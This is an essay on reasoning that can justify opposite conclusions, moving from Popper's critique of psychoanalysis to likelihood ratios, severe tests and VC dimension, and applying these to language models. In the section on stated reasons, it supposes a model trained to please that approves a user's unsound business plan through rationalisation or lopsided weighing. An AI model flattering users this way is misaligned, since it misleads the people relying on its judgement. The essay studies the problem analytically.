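# Reasoning that can justify opposite conclusions: whether it can be tested, and how to detect it in AI systems

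## What it means for reasoning to justify opposite conclusions

Some ways of reasoning can produce a plausible case for a claim and an equally plausible case for its denial. Someone who hears only one case may find it convincing, but it is weak evidence, because the same reasoning would have produced a case whether or not the claim was true. Philosophers of science usually discuss this fault in terms of falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The fault also matters for artificial intelligence, because language models can give long arguments for almost any position, and their users have to decide how much weight those arguments deserve.

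### Popper and Grünbaum on psychoanalysis

In the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), the philosopher Karl Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis can explain both. The first man suffers from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex (a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other), while the second has achieved sublimation, the turning of a forbidden drive toward something admirable. Alfred Adler's rival school, "individual psychology", attributes both acts to feelings of inferiority. The first man needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue.

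Freud's theory and Adler's each fit every human behaviour Popper could think of. Their admirers took this as the best argument for the theories, but Popper came to see it as their weakness. In 1919, while helping Adler in his work with working-class children in Vienna, Popper described to him a case that did not seem to fit his theory. Adler explained it by feelings of inferiority, although he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed the experience was now thousand-and-one-fold. Adler may have interpreted each of the earlier cases in the light of the theory too, and if so, they showed only that the theory could be applied to them.

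Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends starlight passing close to it. Stars around the sun should therefore appear slightly further from it in photographs taken during an eclipse than their night-time positions would suggest. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for this shift in 1919 and found it. If the shift had been clearly absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail.

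A theory that can explain every outcome afterwards can also be used to argue for any outcome beforehand. The two men at the water illustrate explanation after the fact. Suppose instead that a man is still standing on the bank, and an analyst knows everything about his childhood. The analyst can tell one story in which he drowns the child and another in which he saves it, and nothing in the theory, as Popper describes it, favours either story.

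Popper objected that Freud's and Adler's clinical observations could not support their theories, any more than an astrologer's daily successes support astrology. He did not say that Freud and Adler were wrong, and he thought that much of what they had noticed was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology.

Popper insisted in 1974 that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers", a line that Adolf Grünbaum quotes against him in *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*. Grünbaum, a philosopher of science and himself a severe critic of Freud, argued that the theory could be falsified. His favourite counterexample was Freud's theory that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia. As Robinson (1993) explains in *Freud and his Critics*, this theory implies that paranoia should become rarer if people repress homosexuality less. Grünbaum, writing in 1984,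 noted that the taboo on homosexuality had weakened since the 1890s and suggested that it was perhaps not too early to start collecting statistics. If paranoia had not declined as the taboo weakened, that would count against Freud. In *Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (2009) argued that Popper had failed to imagine a behaviour that would contradict the theory and had inferred that there was none.

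This reply seems to succeed against the claim Popper actually made, that no conceivable behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis, because one counterexample refutes a claim of that form. It does much less to support psychoanalysis, and Grünbaum did not intend it to do more. In the Simply Charly interview *Testing Freud* (2010), he called Freudian theory "demonstrably falsifiable" but its clinical support remarkably weak, and pointed out that even "the moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable. The psychologist Louis Sass (1998) granted that the paranoia theory may yield refutable predictions, but thought Grünbaum's critique was one-sided because many of Freud's other claims clearly yield none.

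Another difficulty with the paranoia example is that its prediction depends on an assumption about how public taboo affects private repression. If the statistics had shown no change, a loyal Freudian could have replied that repression had outlasted the taboo. Popper called this kind of rescue a "conventionalist twist" and admitted that it is always possible, for any theory. So the theory may be refutable even if the people who hold it would never accept a refutation.

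### Claims, theories and procedures

A good part of this quarrel comes from using one word, "unfalsifiable", for three different things.

A claim is a single statement. "Paranoia will decline as the taboo weakens" is a falsifiable claim. A soothsayer's prophecy is not falsifiable because it is worded so loosely that hardly any event could contradict it.

A theory is a set of connected claims, and some may be falsifiable while others are not. If Sass is right, psychoanalysis is a mixture of this kind, so the question of whether it is falsifiable has no single answer.

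A reasoning procedure is a repeatable way of getting from a question and some evidence to a conclusion with stated reasons. Examples include Adler's way of handling case histories, a committee's way of judging grant applications, and a computer program's way of answering questions. Procedures are not true or false, so strictly speaking they can't be falsified. Calling a procedure unfalsifiable means that no other evidence would have changed its conclusion.

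A claim can be falsifiable even when the procedure used to defend it lets no result count against it. Popper's example is Marxism. Some of its early formulations, such as Marx's account of the coming social revolution, made testable predictions, which failed. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. In a footnote, Popper proposed a rule of procedure to prevent this. Those who hold a theory should agree beforehand which observations would refute it. He asked whether psychoanalysts had ever done so, and suspected that concepts such as ambivalence, the holding of opposed feelings toward the same thing, made such agreement difficult if not impossible.

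Freud's treatment of his patients' objections is an even clearer example. Robinson reports that in several case histories Freud held an interpretation to be correct because the patient rejected it. In a 1920 case, he attributed a young woman's rejection of his interpretations to a wish to punish him as a stand-in for her father. Freud may have been right about her, since people do reject true accounts of themselves. But if an interpretation is supported whether the patient accepts or rejects it, asking the patient doesn't test it.

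Frank Cioffi, another philosopher and a harsher critic of Freud than Grünbaum, focused on the procedure. In *Freud i idea pseudonauki* (the Polish version of a chapter from a 1998 book), he argues that pseudoscience consists in defective procedures, including refined forms of self-deception, and not just in defective theses. In another interview, Simply Charly's *Analyze This*, he draws a comparison with J. Edgar Hoover, the long-time head of the FBI. When a suspect's conversations contained nothing incriminating, Hoover did not clear him, since a cunning subversive would also have avoided incriminating talk. Cioffi accepted that, but objected that Hoover then treated the possibility of cunning as evidence of guilt, when he should have filed the case as "yet to be decided".

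Hoover was wrong to treat the absence of incriminating statements as evidence of guilt, because an innocent person is at least as likely as a guilty one to say nothing incriminating. How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. "Untestable" is therefore too crude a complaint against Hoover or Adler, since either man could have left the question open and done nothing wrong.

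Treating the charge as one about procedures also gives us something new to test. We can't observe whether feelings of inferiority drove the rescuer into the water, but a procedure yields many conclusions, and some of them will concern questions whose answers are known. Suppose a researcher gave a group of Adlerians a hundred life histories, each ending the day before a decisive act, and had them write down whether to expect a cruel act or a brave one. Half of the acts were cruel and half were brave. If the Adlerians predicted bravery as often before the cruel acts as before the brave ones, their reasoning would carry no information about the acts, however persuasive each write-up was. It would lack discrimination, which is the degree to which a procedure supports a claim more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

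So one output of a procedure may be untestable while the procedure's record over many cases is testable. How much we can learn from that record is an open question, for both people and AI systems, because it has to come from cases that someone can check, and a procedure might do well on those and badly on the rest. The imaginary Adlerians could also predict rescues very well and still be wrong about why people attempt them.

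### Arguing either side on request

A competent barrister can argue for the prosecution one day and the defence the next. This is a skill, and her reasoning is sound, because everyone in the courtroom has agreed that her speech should depend on who hired her. Her reasoning is faulty only if she privately and sincerely asks herself whether the defendant did it, and her answer still depends on who is paying her.

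The same distinction applies to a language model. If one user tells the model to defend a tax, another tells it to attack the tax, and it writes a good essay for each, this shows that the model follows instructions. To find out whether it discriminates between the two positions, we need to see what it concludes when someone asks which side is right without stating a preference. Even then, two opposite answers do not prove a fault, since sound reasoners can disagree when the available evidence leaves more than one answer reasonable.

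Being unable to argue both sides doesn't show that someone reasons well. In Popper's story, Adler reached the same conclusion every time. A dogmatist who cannot construct the opposing case may be no better at telling true conclusions from false ones than the most fluent advocate. But fluency hides the problem, because someone who can find respectable reasons for anything will always have reasons for the conclusion they want, and may not notice that they wanted it before they found the reasons.

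Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has given this weakness a name that has caught on among people who argue about technology. It comes from "galaxy-brained", internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it has lost touch with good sense. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Buterin (2025) asks how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to argue for whatever one has already decided on other grounds. He compares the idea to falsifiability: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". He draws his examples from the communities around AI, cryptocurrency and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. As defences, he recommends holding firm moral principles that override clever reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort one's judgement.

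One of Buterin's examples is choosing a job. He advises people who hope to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress on the most advanced fully autonomous AI. This rule guards against reasoning that supports accepting an offer however the company behaves. A candidate who wants the job can say that a responsible company deserves help, or that a reckless one needs careful people on the inside even more. Adler's argument similarly ended with inferiority either way.

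The advice works by keeping such arguments from affecting the decision. But a fixed rule gives the same answer at every company it covers, including any where the candidate really would have done some good, so it can resist abuse without telling good cases from bad ones. Any good judgement in a fixed rule went into choosing it. Someone who wants to defend Buterin's rule therefore has to show that people who reason case by case about attractive jobs do worse than people who don't. That seems likely to people who have watched colleagues talk themselves into things, but it is a factual claim and could be false.

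### Stated reasons and the reasons that did the work

Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is text in which the model works through a question before it answers. This text may sometimes record how the model reached its answer, but it can't be assumed to. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which the stated reasons reflect what produced the answer.

Rationalisation and motivated reasoning are two failures that are easy to confuse. Rationalisation is giving reasons for a conclusion that something other than those reasons had fixed. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a wanted conclusion by stressing what favours it and playing down what does not. Suppose training has left a model inclined to please, and a user asks it whether her business plan is sound. If the model is rationalising, the inclination fixes the answer as "yes" before the model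 writes anything, and replacing its reasons with others would not change that answer. If the model is engaged in motivated reasoning, it does weigh the plan, but it spends three paragraphs on the growing market and half a sentence on the falling margins, and then approves.

The rationalising model's chain of thought is unfaithful, because the stated reasons did not produce the answer. The motivated model's chain of thought may be faithful, because the lopsided weighing did produce the answer, and the model might have said no if the market had been shrinking. Under a strict enough definition, this chain is still unfaithful because it omits the wish to please that biased the weighing. But a model could state that wish explicitly and still weigh the plan just as badly. Its reasoning would then be motivated even though its chain of thought was faithful under any definition.

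Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nothing else is wrong with it. If a model gets 17 × 24 right by some internal shortcut and then writes out the long multiplication taught in schools, the written steps don't describe how it got the answer. The model may still answer such questions correctly nearly every time.

A motive does not always prevent a model from distinguishing sound plans from unsound ones. Suppose the eager-to-please model approves 95 of every 100 sound plans and 60 of every 100 unsound ones. Its approval is only weak evidence that a plan is sound, but its disapproval is fairly strong evidence that a plan is unsound, because it rejects 40 of every 100 unsound plans and only 5 of every 100 sound ones.

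## How to measure whether a procedure separates true from false

Suppose a procedure tries to build a good case for each of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and succeeds with 95 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones. If we pick one of these 185 cases at random, the chance that its claim is true is 95 in 185, or about 51%, compared with 50% for a claim picked at random from all 200. If the procedure had succeeded with only 10 of the false claims, the chance would be 95 in 105, or about 90%.

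The case we read might be word for word the same in both situations. The situations differ in how often the procedure makes a good case for something false, which we can't learn by rereading one good case.

The likelihood ratio of a good case is 95/90, or about 1.06, in the first situation and 95/10, or 9.5, in the second. To update a starting belief, we write it as odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiply by the ratio. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 9.5 turns these into 9.5 to 9, or a chance of about 51%, so even a procedure that discriminates well leaves a claim this unlikely at roughly even odds.

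As with the eager-to-please model's disapproval, a failure to make a case can change our belief more than a success. If the procedure makes a case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a failure lowers our belief in a claim from 50% to 33%, but it fails for only 15 of the 200 claims.

Researchers can estimate the two rates by running a procedure on claims they already know to be true or false. Judges' acceptance rates for arguments on assigned sides are estimates of this kind. Detecting a small difference between the rates takes many claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 430 true claims and 430 false ones, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

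The ratio also depends on which false claims are tested. Suppose that 90 of the 100 false claims are absurd, and the procedure makes a good case for only 2% of those, while the other 10 are plausible and it makes a good case for 82% of them. The overall rate is 10%, so the ratio is 9.5. For the plausible claims alone, which are the ones people argue about, the ratio is only 95/82, or about 1.16.

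### Searching for a good case

So far, the procedure has had one attempt at each claim. In practice, people who want an argument keep looking until they find one. A language model makes this easy because it can write twenty essays and the user needs only the best one.

Suppose one attempt to argue for a claim yields a passable argument 50% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a passable argument from a single attempt raises belief in the claim from 50% to 83%. Now suppose a searcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows us a passable argument if there is one. If the claim is false, all 20 attempts fail with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the searcher finds at least one passable argument about 88% of the time. If the claim is true, the searcher almost always finds one.

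| Attempts | Finds an argument if the claim is true | Finds an argument if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5.00 | 83% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 2.37 | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.53 | 61% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 1.01 | 50% |

Each attempt is as informative as ever, but the searcher ruins the evidence by reporting a success and leaving out the failures. If we knew how many attempts succeeded and failed, we would learn far more from 20 attempts than from one. Finding two passable arguments in 20 attempts is about 1,600 times as probable for a false claim as for a true one, while finding 10 is about 27,000 times as probable for a true claim as for a false one. Asking an advocate how many arguments they discarded is therefore more useful than asking most questions about the argument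 itself.

The 88% figure depends on the attempts being independent, which they rarely are. Twenty essays by one writer share that writer's blind spots, so if the first fails, the others are more likely to fail too, and the search succeeds less often than the table shows. But a writer who studies the objections to each draft may do better than one who starts over each time.

Searching for a passable argument weakens the test less when arguments for false claims rarely pass. Suppose a stricter reader accepts 20% of the arguments for true claims and 0.5% of the arguments for false ones. After 20 attempts per claim, about 99% of true claims and 9.5% of false ones have at least one accepted argument, so the ratio is still above 10. Mathematics is the extreme case because a false theorem has no valid proof. A valid proof found after ten years of failed attempts is as conclusive as one found on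 the first try. Arguments about business plans or tax policy have no comparable check, so the number of attempts matters a great deal in those areas.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Even before a procedure runs, probability theory restricts where it can be expected to take us. Let H be the claim and E the event that the procedure produces a good case for it. If H is true, it is true either along with E or without E, so

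P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Hence

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E).

The left side is the prior, our belief before the procedure runs. The right side is the average of the possible posteriors, our beliefs afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. In the example with rates of 95% and 90%, the procedure finds a good case 92.5% of the time, which raises our belief to 51.4%, and finds none 7.5% of the time, which lowers it to 33.3%. The weighted average is 50%. With rates of 95% and 10%, the possible posteriors are much further apart, at 90.5% and 5.3%, but the weighted average is still 50%.

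LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a web forum about rationality, also calls this principle "the law of total expectation". An average can't be lower than all of the numbers that go into it. So if one result of a test would raise our belief in a claim, another possible result must lower it, and no test can be expected to support a claim under every possible result.

By this rule, Freud could count a patient's rejection of an interpretation as evidence for it only if he also counted acceptance as evidence against it. Hoover could treat innocent conversation as evidence of guilt only if he also treated incriminating conversation as evidence of innocence.

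We can expect to become more confident as long as the possible losses of confidence make up for it, although people sometimes take the principle to rule this out. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through an example with two rival accounts of a repeated trial. In the first, the chance of success is exactly one half, while in the second it could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An analyst who starts at 50% for each account and sees five successes in a row should give the second account a probability of 16/19, or about 84%.

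She gives the sixth trial about an 80% chance of success, which would raise her belief to about 90%. A failure, which has about a 20% chance, would lower it to about 60%. So she will probably gain about 6 percentage points but may lose about 24, and the average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly her current belief of 16/19. Metodiev and colleagues point out that her expected belief stays the same however far ahead she looks, whether to the next observation or the next 100 billion. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the Martingale Score for language models is named after it.

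The analyst uses her own probabilities to work out what to expect, so the principle tests whether her beliefs fit together, not whether they are right. Suppose a reader believes that a procedure makes good cases for 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, when the second rate is really 90%. He updates correctly given what he believes, but he sees a good case 92.5% of the time and moves from 50% to 90.5% whenever he does. Over many claims, half of them true, his final beliefs average about 84%, which reveals a mistake that no single update would show.

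Some bad reasoners also satisfy the principle. A man who never changes his mind does, because his posterior always equals his prior. The principle doesn't require him to consider the evidence unless we also assume Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Metodiev and colleagues argue that Bayes' rule is the only rule consistent with the principle, which would seem to exclude him, but they acknowledge that one of their assumptions already uses Bayes' rule.

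To measure whether a procedure separates true claims from false ones, we have to look at the two groups separately. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes two models that each start with a probability of 50%. When a model is true, the data raise its probability to 60% on average, and when it is false, they lower it to 40%. The average gain and the average loss must cancel, so they are equal, and their size depends on how informative the data are.

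The same calculation gives a simple measure of discrimination, the gap between average confidence in true claims and in false ones. With rates of 95% and 10%, someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly ends up on average at 86% for true claims and 14% for false ones, a gap of 72 percentage points. With rates of 95% and 90%, the averages are 50.5% and 49.5%, so the gap is about 1 point, and for the stubborn man it is zero.

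### Severe tests

All of this relies on a prior, and people can disagree about what it should be. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has a standard that doesn't need one. Dale (2022) quotes weak and full versions of it in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*. Under the weak severity principle, data are not good evidence for a claim if they came from a test that had very little chance of exposing the claim as false. Under the full principle, data are good evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test.

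A procedure that makes a good case for 90% of false claims has only a 10% chance of exposing a false claim by failing to find a good case for it, so passing the test means little. If the procedure makes a good case for only 10% of false claims, the chance of exposure is 90%. Repeated attempts lower that chance. If each attempt has a 90% chance of failing to find an argument for a false claim, a searcher who makes 20 attempts has only a 12% chance of finding none. Judging how severe a test was therefore requires knowing about the whole search.

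Suppose a claim has only one chance in a thousand of being true, and it passes the test, which had a 90% chance of exposing it if it were false. With a likelihood ratio of 9.5, the claim's probability is still below 1%. A Bayesian will object that focusing on severity obscures the fact that the claim is almost certainly false. Mayo's followers can answer that severity measures how hard a test the claim has passed, not how probable the claim is. This seems a fair answer when judging a procedure rather than a particular claim, because a procedure's chance of exposing errors does not depend on what anyone believed beforehand.

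Severity also has a practical advantage. A claim can be false in many ways. If a drug does not cure headaches, patients may have improved because they expected to, or because headaches pass. A Bayesian has to weight these possibilities and combine them into one probability of the evidence given that the claim is false. Someone checking severity can ask separately whether the trial would have exposed each one.

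But the weak principle is not enough by itself, because we also need to know how often a test rejects true claims. A test that passes one claim in a hundred at random has a 99% chance of rejecting a false claim, but passing it is no evidence that a claim is true, since a true claim is just as likely to be rejected.

Dale finds the probabilistic definition of a severe test elusive and proposes counting instead. His measure, which he calls surprise, is the share of possible patterns of observations that a hypothesis rules out. A claim and its denial can both score zero on this measure. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever, and consider the claim that it will come up heads only finitely many times. Any finite record of tosses is compatible with the claim, because the later tosses might all be tails, and with its denial, because heads might keep turning up.

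### Counting the answers a theory can fit

Dale's measure belongs to a family of measures that don't require knowing which claims are true, as estimating a likelihood ratio does. To measure a theory's flexibility, we only have to know which sets of answers it could accommodate. The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, the study of when a rule that fits past examples will work on new ones.

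Go back to the imaginary Adlerians and give them just three life histories, with a mild, a middling and a harsh childhood. Each history ends in a cruel act or a brave one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of endings. Someone who predicts that all three acts will be brave fits one pattern. Someone who says that cruelty begins above some level of hardship, without saying which level, fits four:

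- all three acts are brave;
- only the act after the harsh childhood is cruel;
- the acts after the middling and harsh childhoods are cruel;
- all three acts are cruel.

If the theory also allows the opposite effect, where milder childhoods lead to cruelty, it fits six patterns. A theory in which feelings of inferiority can lead to either act, whatever the childhood, fits all eight.

| Theory | Patterns it fits | Share ruled out | Rademacher complexity |
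|---|---|---|---|
| All three acts are brave | 1 of 8 | 7/8 | 0 |
| Cruelty begins above some level of hardship | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Some level of hardship separates cruel from brave, either way round | 6 of 8 | 1/4 | 5/6 |
| Inferiority can lead to either act | 8 of 8 | 0 | 1 |

A theory shatters a set of cases if it can fit every possible pattern of answers to them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of cases that a theory can shatter. It is infinite for the inferiority theory, which shatters the three histories and would shatter any larger number. It is 1 for the theory that cruelty begins above some level of hardship. That theory can fit either ending to one history, but it can't fit two histories where the milder childhood leads to cruelty and the harsher one to bravery. If the theory could place cruelty either above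 or below that level, its VC dimension would be 2.

Rademacher complexity, in the last column, measures how well a theory can fit random answers. We label each case by a coin toss and find the version of the theory that agrees best with the labels (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). That version's score is the share of labels it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, and the Rademacher complexity is the average score over all possible labellings. The theory that cruelty begins above some level of hardship fits four of the eight labellings perfectly, for a score of 1 on each. On each of the other four, it gets two labels right and one wrong, for a score of 1/3. The average is 2/3.

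With three histories, even a fairly rigid theory fits half of the possible patterns, but the difference between rigid and flexible theories grows quickly with more cases. Twenty histories have 1,048,576 possible patterns, and the theory that cruelty begins above some level of hardship fits 21 of them. If a coin toss decided each ending, that theory would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of fitting all 20, while the inferiority theory would be certain to fit them.

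Flexibility is connected to the likelihood ratio because the share of patterns that a theory can fit is the probability that it would fit if the answers were pure chance, which is one of the ways the theory might be wrong. Balduzzi (2011), in *Falsification and future performance*, prefers measures of this kind to the VC dimension because they count the patterns a theory rules out on the actual data.

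We can also use the counts to judge how far to trust a theory on new cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state that, with high probability, the error rate on new cases is at most the error rate on the old ones, plus twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the number of cases grows. For three histories and a complexity of 2/3, this bound is over 100%, so it is uninformative. With enough cases it becomes useful for the theories about hardship, but never for the inferiority theory, because that theory's complexity stays at 1.

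Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, states a similar result in terms of falsifiability, which he measures by how many possible answers a theory fails to explain. The more it fails to explain, the closer the accuracy of its best predictions will be to the accuracy of its explanations after the fact. The result concerns only the gap between the two, so a falsifiable theory may explain the facts badly and predict just as badly.

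A theory that rules out many outcomes can be tested meaningfully, but it still has to pass the test, and it may not separate true from false at all. For example, the prediction that everyone will be brave rules out seven of the eight possible patterns, but someone who always makes that prediction does nothing to distinguish people who will be brave from people who won't.

### Popper's dimension and the choice of questions

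In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed a measure similar to the VC dimension, decades before the VC dimension was introduced. He defined a theory as having dimension *d* if no set of *d* observations can refute it but some set of *d* + 1 can. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) shows that the two dimensions can differ greatly.

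They imagine plotting people by weight, height and waist size and trying to separate the women from the men with a flat surface, or hyperplane. With only two measurements, the surface is a straight line. If three points don't lie in a row, a line can separate them however they are labelled. Any four points can be labelled in a way that no line can separate. For example, if the points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. So the VC dimension is three for two measurements. In general it is n + 1 for n measurements, which makes it four for weight, height and waist size.

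Popper's dimension for the same theory is 2, however many measurements there are. Any two distinct points can be separated, but three points in a row, labelled woman, man, woman, cannot. Corfield and colleagues give an example:

- a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist;
- a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist;
- a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist.

These three people refute the theory. One such set of cases is enough for Popper's measure, but the VC dimension stops at a given number only if every larger set of cases has some labelling that the theory cannot fit.

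Corfield and colleagues consider whether Popper made a mistake. He seems not to have followed his own definition when he gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, since three points on a straight line would refute it. Their more charitable reading is that Popper had in mind a scientist who looks for a case that would refute the theory, whereas statistical learning theory usually deals with cases that arrive at random. A 2013 chapter, *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, also suggests this explanation and finds concepts closer to Popper's in settings where the learner chooses which cases to ask about.

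Dale gives an example in which this choice matters a great deal. A theory holds that the answer to every even-numbered question is "no" and leaves the odd-numbered ones open. We will never test it if we only receive odd-numbered questions, but if we can choose, one even-numbered question is enough. The charitable reading therefore seems more useful for testing a reasoner, whether a person or a language model, because the tester can choose the questions. The tester still needs random questions to estimate how often the reasoner goes wrong in ordinary use, since questions chosen to cause errors will exaggerate the rate.

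Popper was wrong to think that a theory with fewer adjustable parameters is easier to falsify. He counted sine waves among the simple curves, but von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that a sine wave with one adjustable frequency has an infinite VC dimension when it is used to label points by whether the wave is above or below zero. However many points we want, we can place them so that a fast enough wave will fit any labelling of them.

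### Why free text is harder

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state their theory's assumptions. The cases are independent draws from a single source that does not change over time. Each case has a label that shows whether a prediction was right. We have to choose the set of permitted rules and measure its flexibility before looking at the data.

Written arguments fit all of these assumptions poorly. A question about raising a tax and a question about cutting it are hardly independent, and the questions researchers can check may not come from the same source as the ones people most want answered. Balduzzi's 2014 results address part of this problem, because they extend to sequences of cases chosen by an adversary, without assuming independent draws. But he concedes that no setting that learning theorists have studied adequately captures how scientists reason.

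The permitted range is harder to determine. The theory about hardship had one adjustable level, so we could list every pattern it allowed. An essayist can add a new assumption partway through, as the loyal Freudian did when he said that repression had outlasted the taboo, so we can't list in advance everything the essayist might say. If we allow every possible argument, the range will include every pattern of answers, and careful and careless writers will both get the maximum score on all our measures.

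That score would not prove that a particular writer reasons badly, because a person who could argue for anything may still choose well among the arguments available. Bounds based on flexibility have to cover the worst rule in the range, but von Luxburg and Schölkopf report the common criticism that real methods do not tend to pick it.

"Fit" also has no obvious meaning for essays. We can check whether a line separates the women from the men, but whether an essay makes a good case is a matter of judgement. A lenient reader will find that the essayist can defend all eight patterns, while a strict one may find that she can defend only three, so any measurement of her flexibility depends partly on who reads her essays.

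We can still borrow the idea behind Rademacher complexity and test how well a language model defends randomly chosen answers. A researcher could take 100 yes/no questions with known answers, toss a coin for each, and ask the model to write an essay defending whichever answer the coin picked. Readers who know neither the right answers nor how the sides were chosen would then mark each essay as convincing or not. If they accept 95% of the essays for right answers and 90% of those for wrong ones, then a reader's acceptance of an essay favors its answer being right by a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. This test would not measure how well the model chooses a side when nobody assigns one.

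## Telling it apart from sound reasoning about an ambiguous question

Two analysts read the same file on a company. One expects it to go bankrupt within five years and the other expects it to survive. In five years we will know who was right, and with enough companies we could measure how well each analyst distinguishes those that fail from those that survive. Today we have only the file and two confident reports. The analysts may have found reasons for what they were already inclined to believe, or the question may be ambiguous and both answers may be reasonable given the evidence.

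Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can ever do that.

### Whether the same evidence can support opposite beliefs

Uniqueness is the thesis that, for any claim and any body of evidence, a rational person can take only one attitude to the claim. That attitude could be belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or a degree of confidence, such as 62%. Permissivism denies this and holds that in some cases more than one attitude is rational. If the two analysts really have the same evidence, uniqueness implies that at least one of them has made a mistake, while permissivism leaves open that neither has.

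In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism, partly with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone on one side is irrational. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors at a trial, for instance, bring different life experience to the case. Schoenfield accepts that this explains some disagreements but doubts that it explains the one about dinosaurs, because palaeontologists get their relevant evidence from books and papers they can all read. If every small difference in experience counted as relevant evidence, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might claim to know as much about dinosaurs as a palaeontologist does.

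Schoenfield also argues that uniqueness requires too much precision. It implies that observing some exact number of black ravens, say 28, makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while observing 27 does not. No general principle of reasoning determines such a number. This seems right, but it supports only a mild permissivism. Someone could agree that any confidence between 60% and 65% is rational and still deny that the same evidence ever permits one person to believe a claim and another to disbelieve it. The case for permitting both depends much more on examples like that of the palaeontologists.

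Roger White argued against the stronger permission in 2005. Suppose the evidence permits us either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it. We can study the evidence, or take one of two pills at random, one of which causes belief and the other disbelief. Both methods end in a rational belief, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying the evidence, even though anyone who wanted the truth would study it rather than take a pill.

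Schoenfield answers that what people should believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, which are their ways of weighing any possible body of evidence to decide what to think. Part of holding such standards is expecting them to lead to the truth. A person therefore has a reason to refuse a pill that changes her belief or her standards. If it changes only her belief, she may end up believing something that is wrong by her own standards, and if it changes her standards, it replaces ones she trusts with ones she trusts less.

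White's side can then ask why she trusts her own standards if others are equally rational. Schoenfield concedes that she has no reason independent of those standards, but adds that defenders of uniqueness have the same problem, because they too rely on their own standards when they argue that theirs are the only rational ones. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, also concludes that White's 2005 arguments fail. He addresses a version of the dispute among Bayesians, some of whom allow rational people to start from different probabilities.

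This reply explains why the permissivist herself would refuse the pill, but it is much less help to anyone deciding whether to rely on her. Schoenfield allows that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint, and the rest of us are often judging from that standpoint. Suppose that 50 of 100 palaeontologists think an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and 50 think volcanoes did, and that they would have split the same way whichever was true. Permissivism can count all 100 as rational, but a layman who asks one of them learns nothing about what killed the dinosaurs, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

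It also doesn't excuse one reasoner who confidently reaches both conclusions. Schoenfield says explicitly that no single set of standards supports both believing and disbelieving a claim on the same evidence. An analyst who reads the same file twice and reaches opposite verdicts has either changed her standards or failed to apply them. The case of a language model that gives opposite answers in separate runs is less clear. If we treat the runs as different reasoners, each with their own standards, each answer might be defensible. But a user who sees one run would be in the same position as the layman who asks one palaeontologist.

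### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Schoenfield's larger aim is to decide how we should react when we learn that something irrelevant caused a belief. In one of her cases, an evil scientist tosses a coin to decide whether to make the arguments for a claim or the arguments against it look good to you. If you learn this, you should become much less confident, because your belief may well be irrational. In another case, a woman learns that she believes in God only because of the community she grew up in, and that elsewhere she would have become an atheist on the same evidence. Schoenfield assumes that both beliefs would be rational, and argues that the woman need not lose much confidence.

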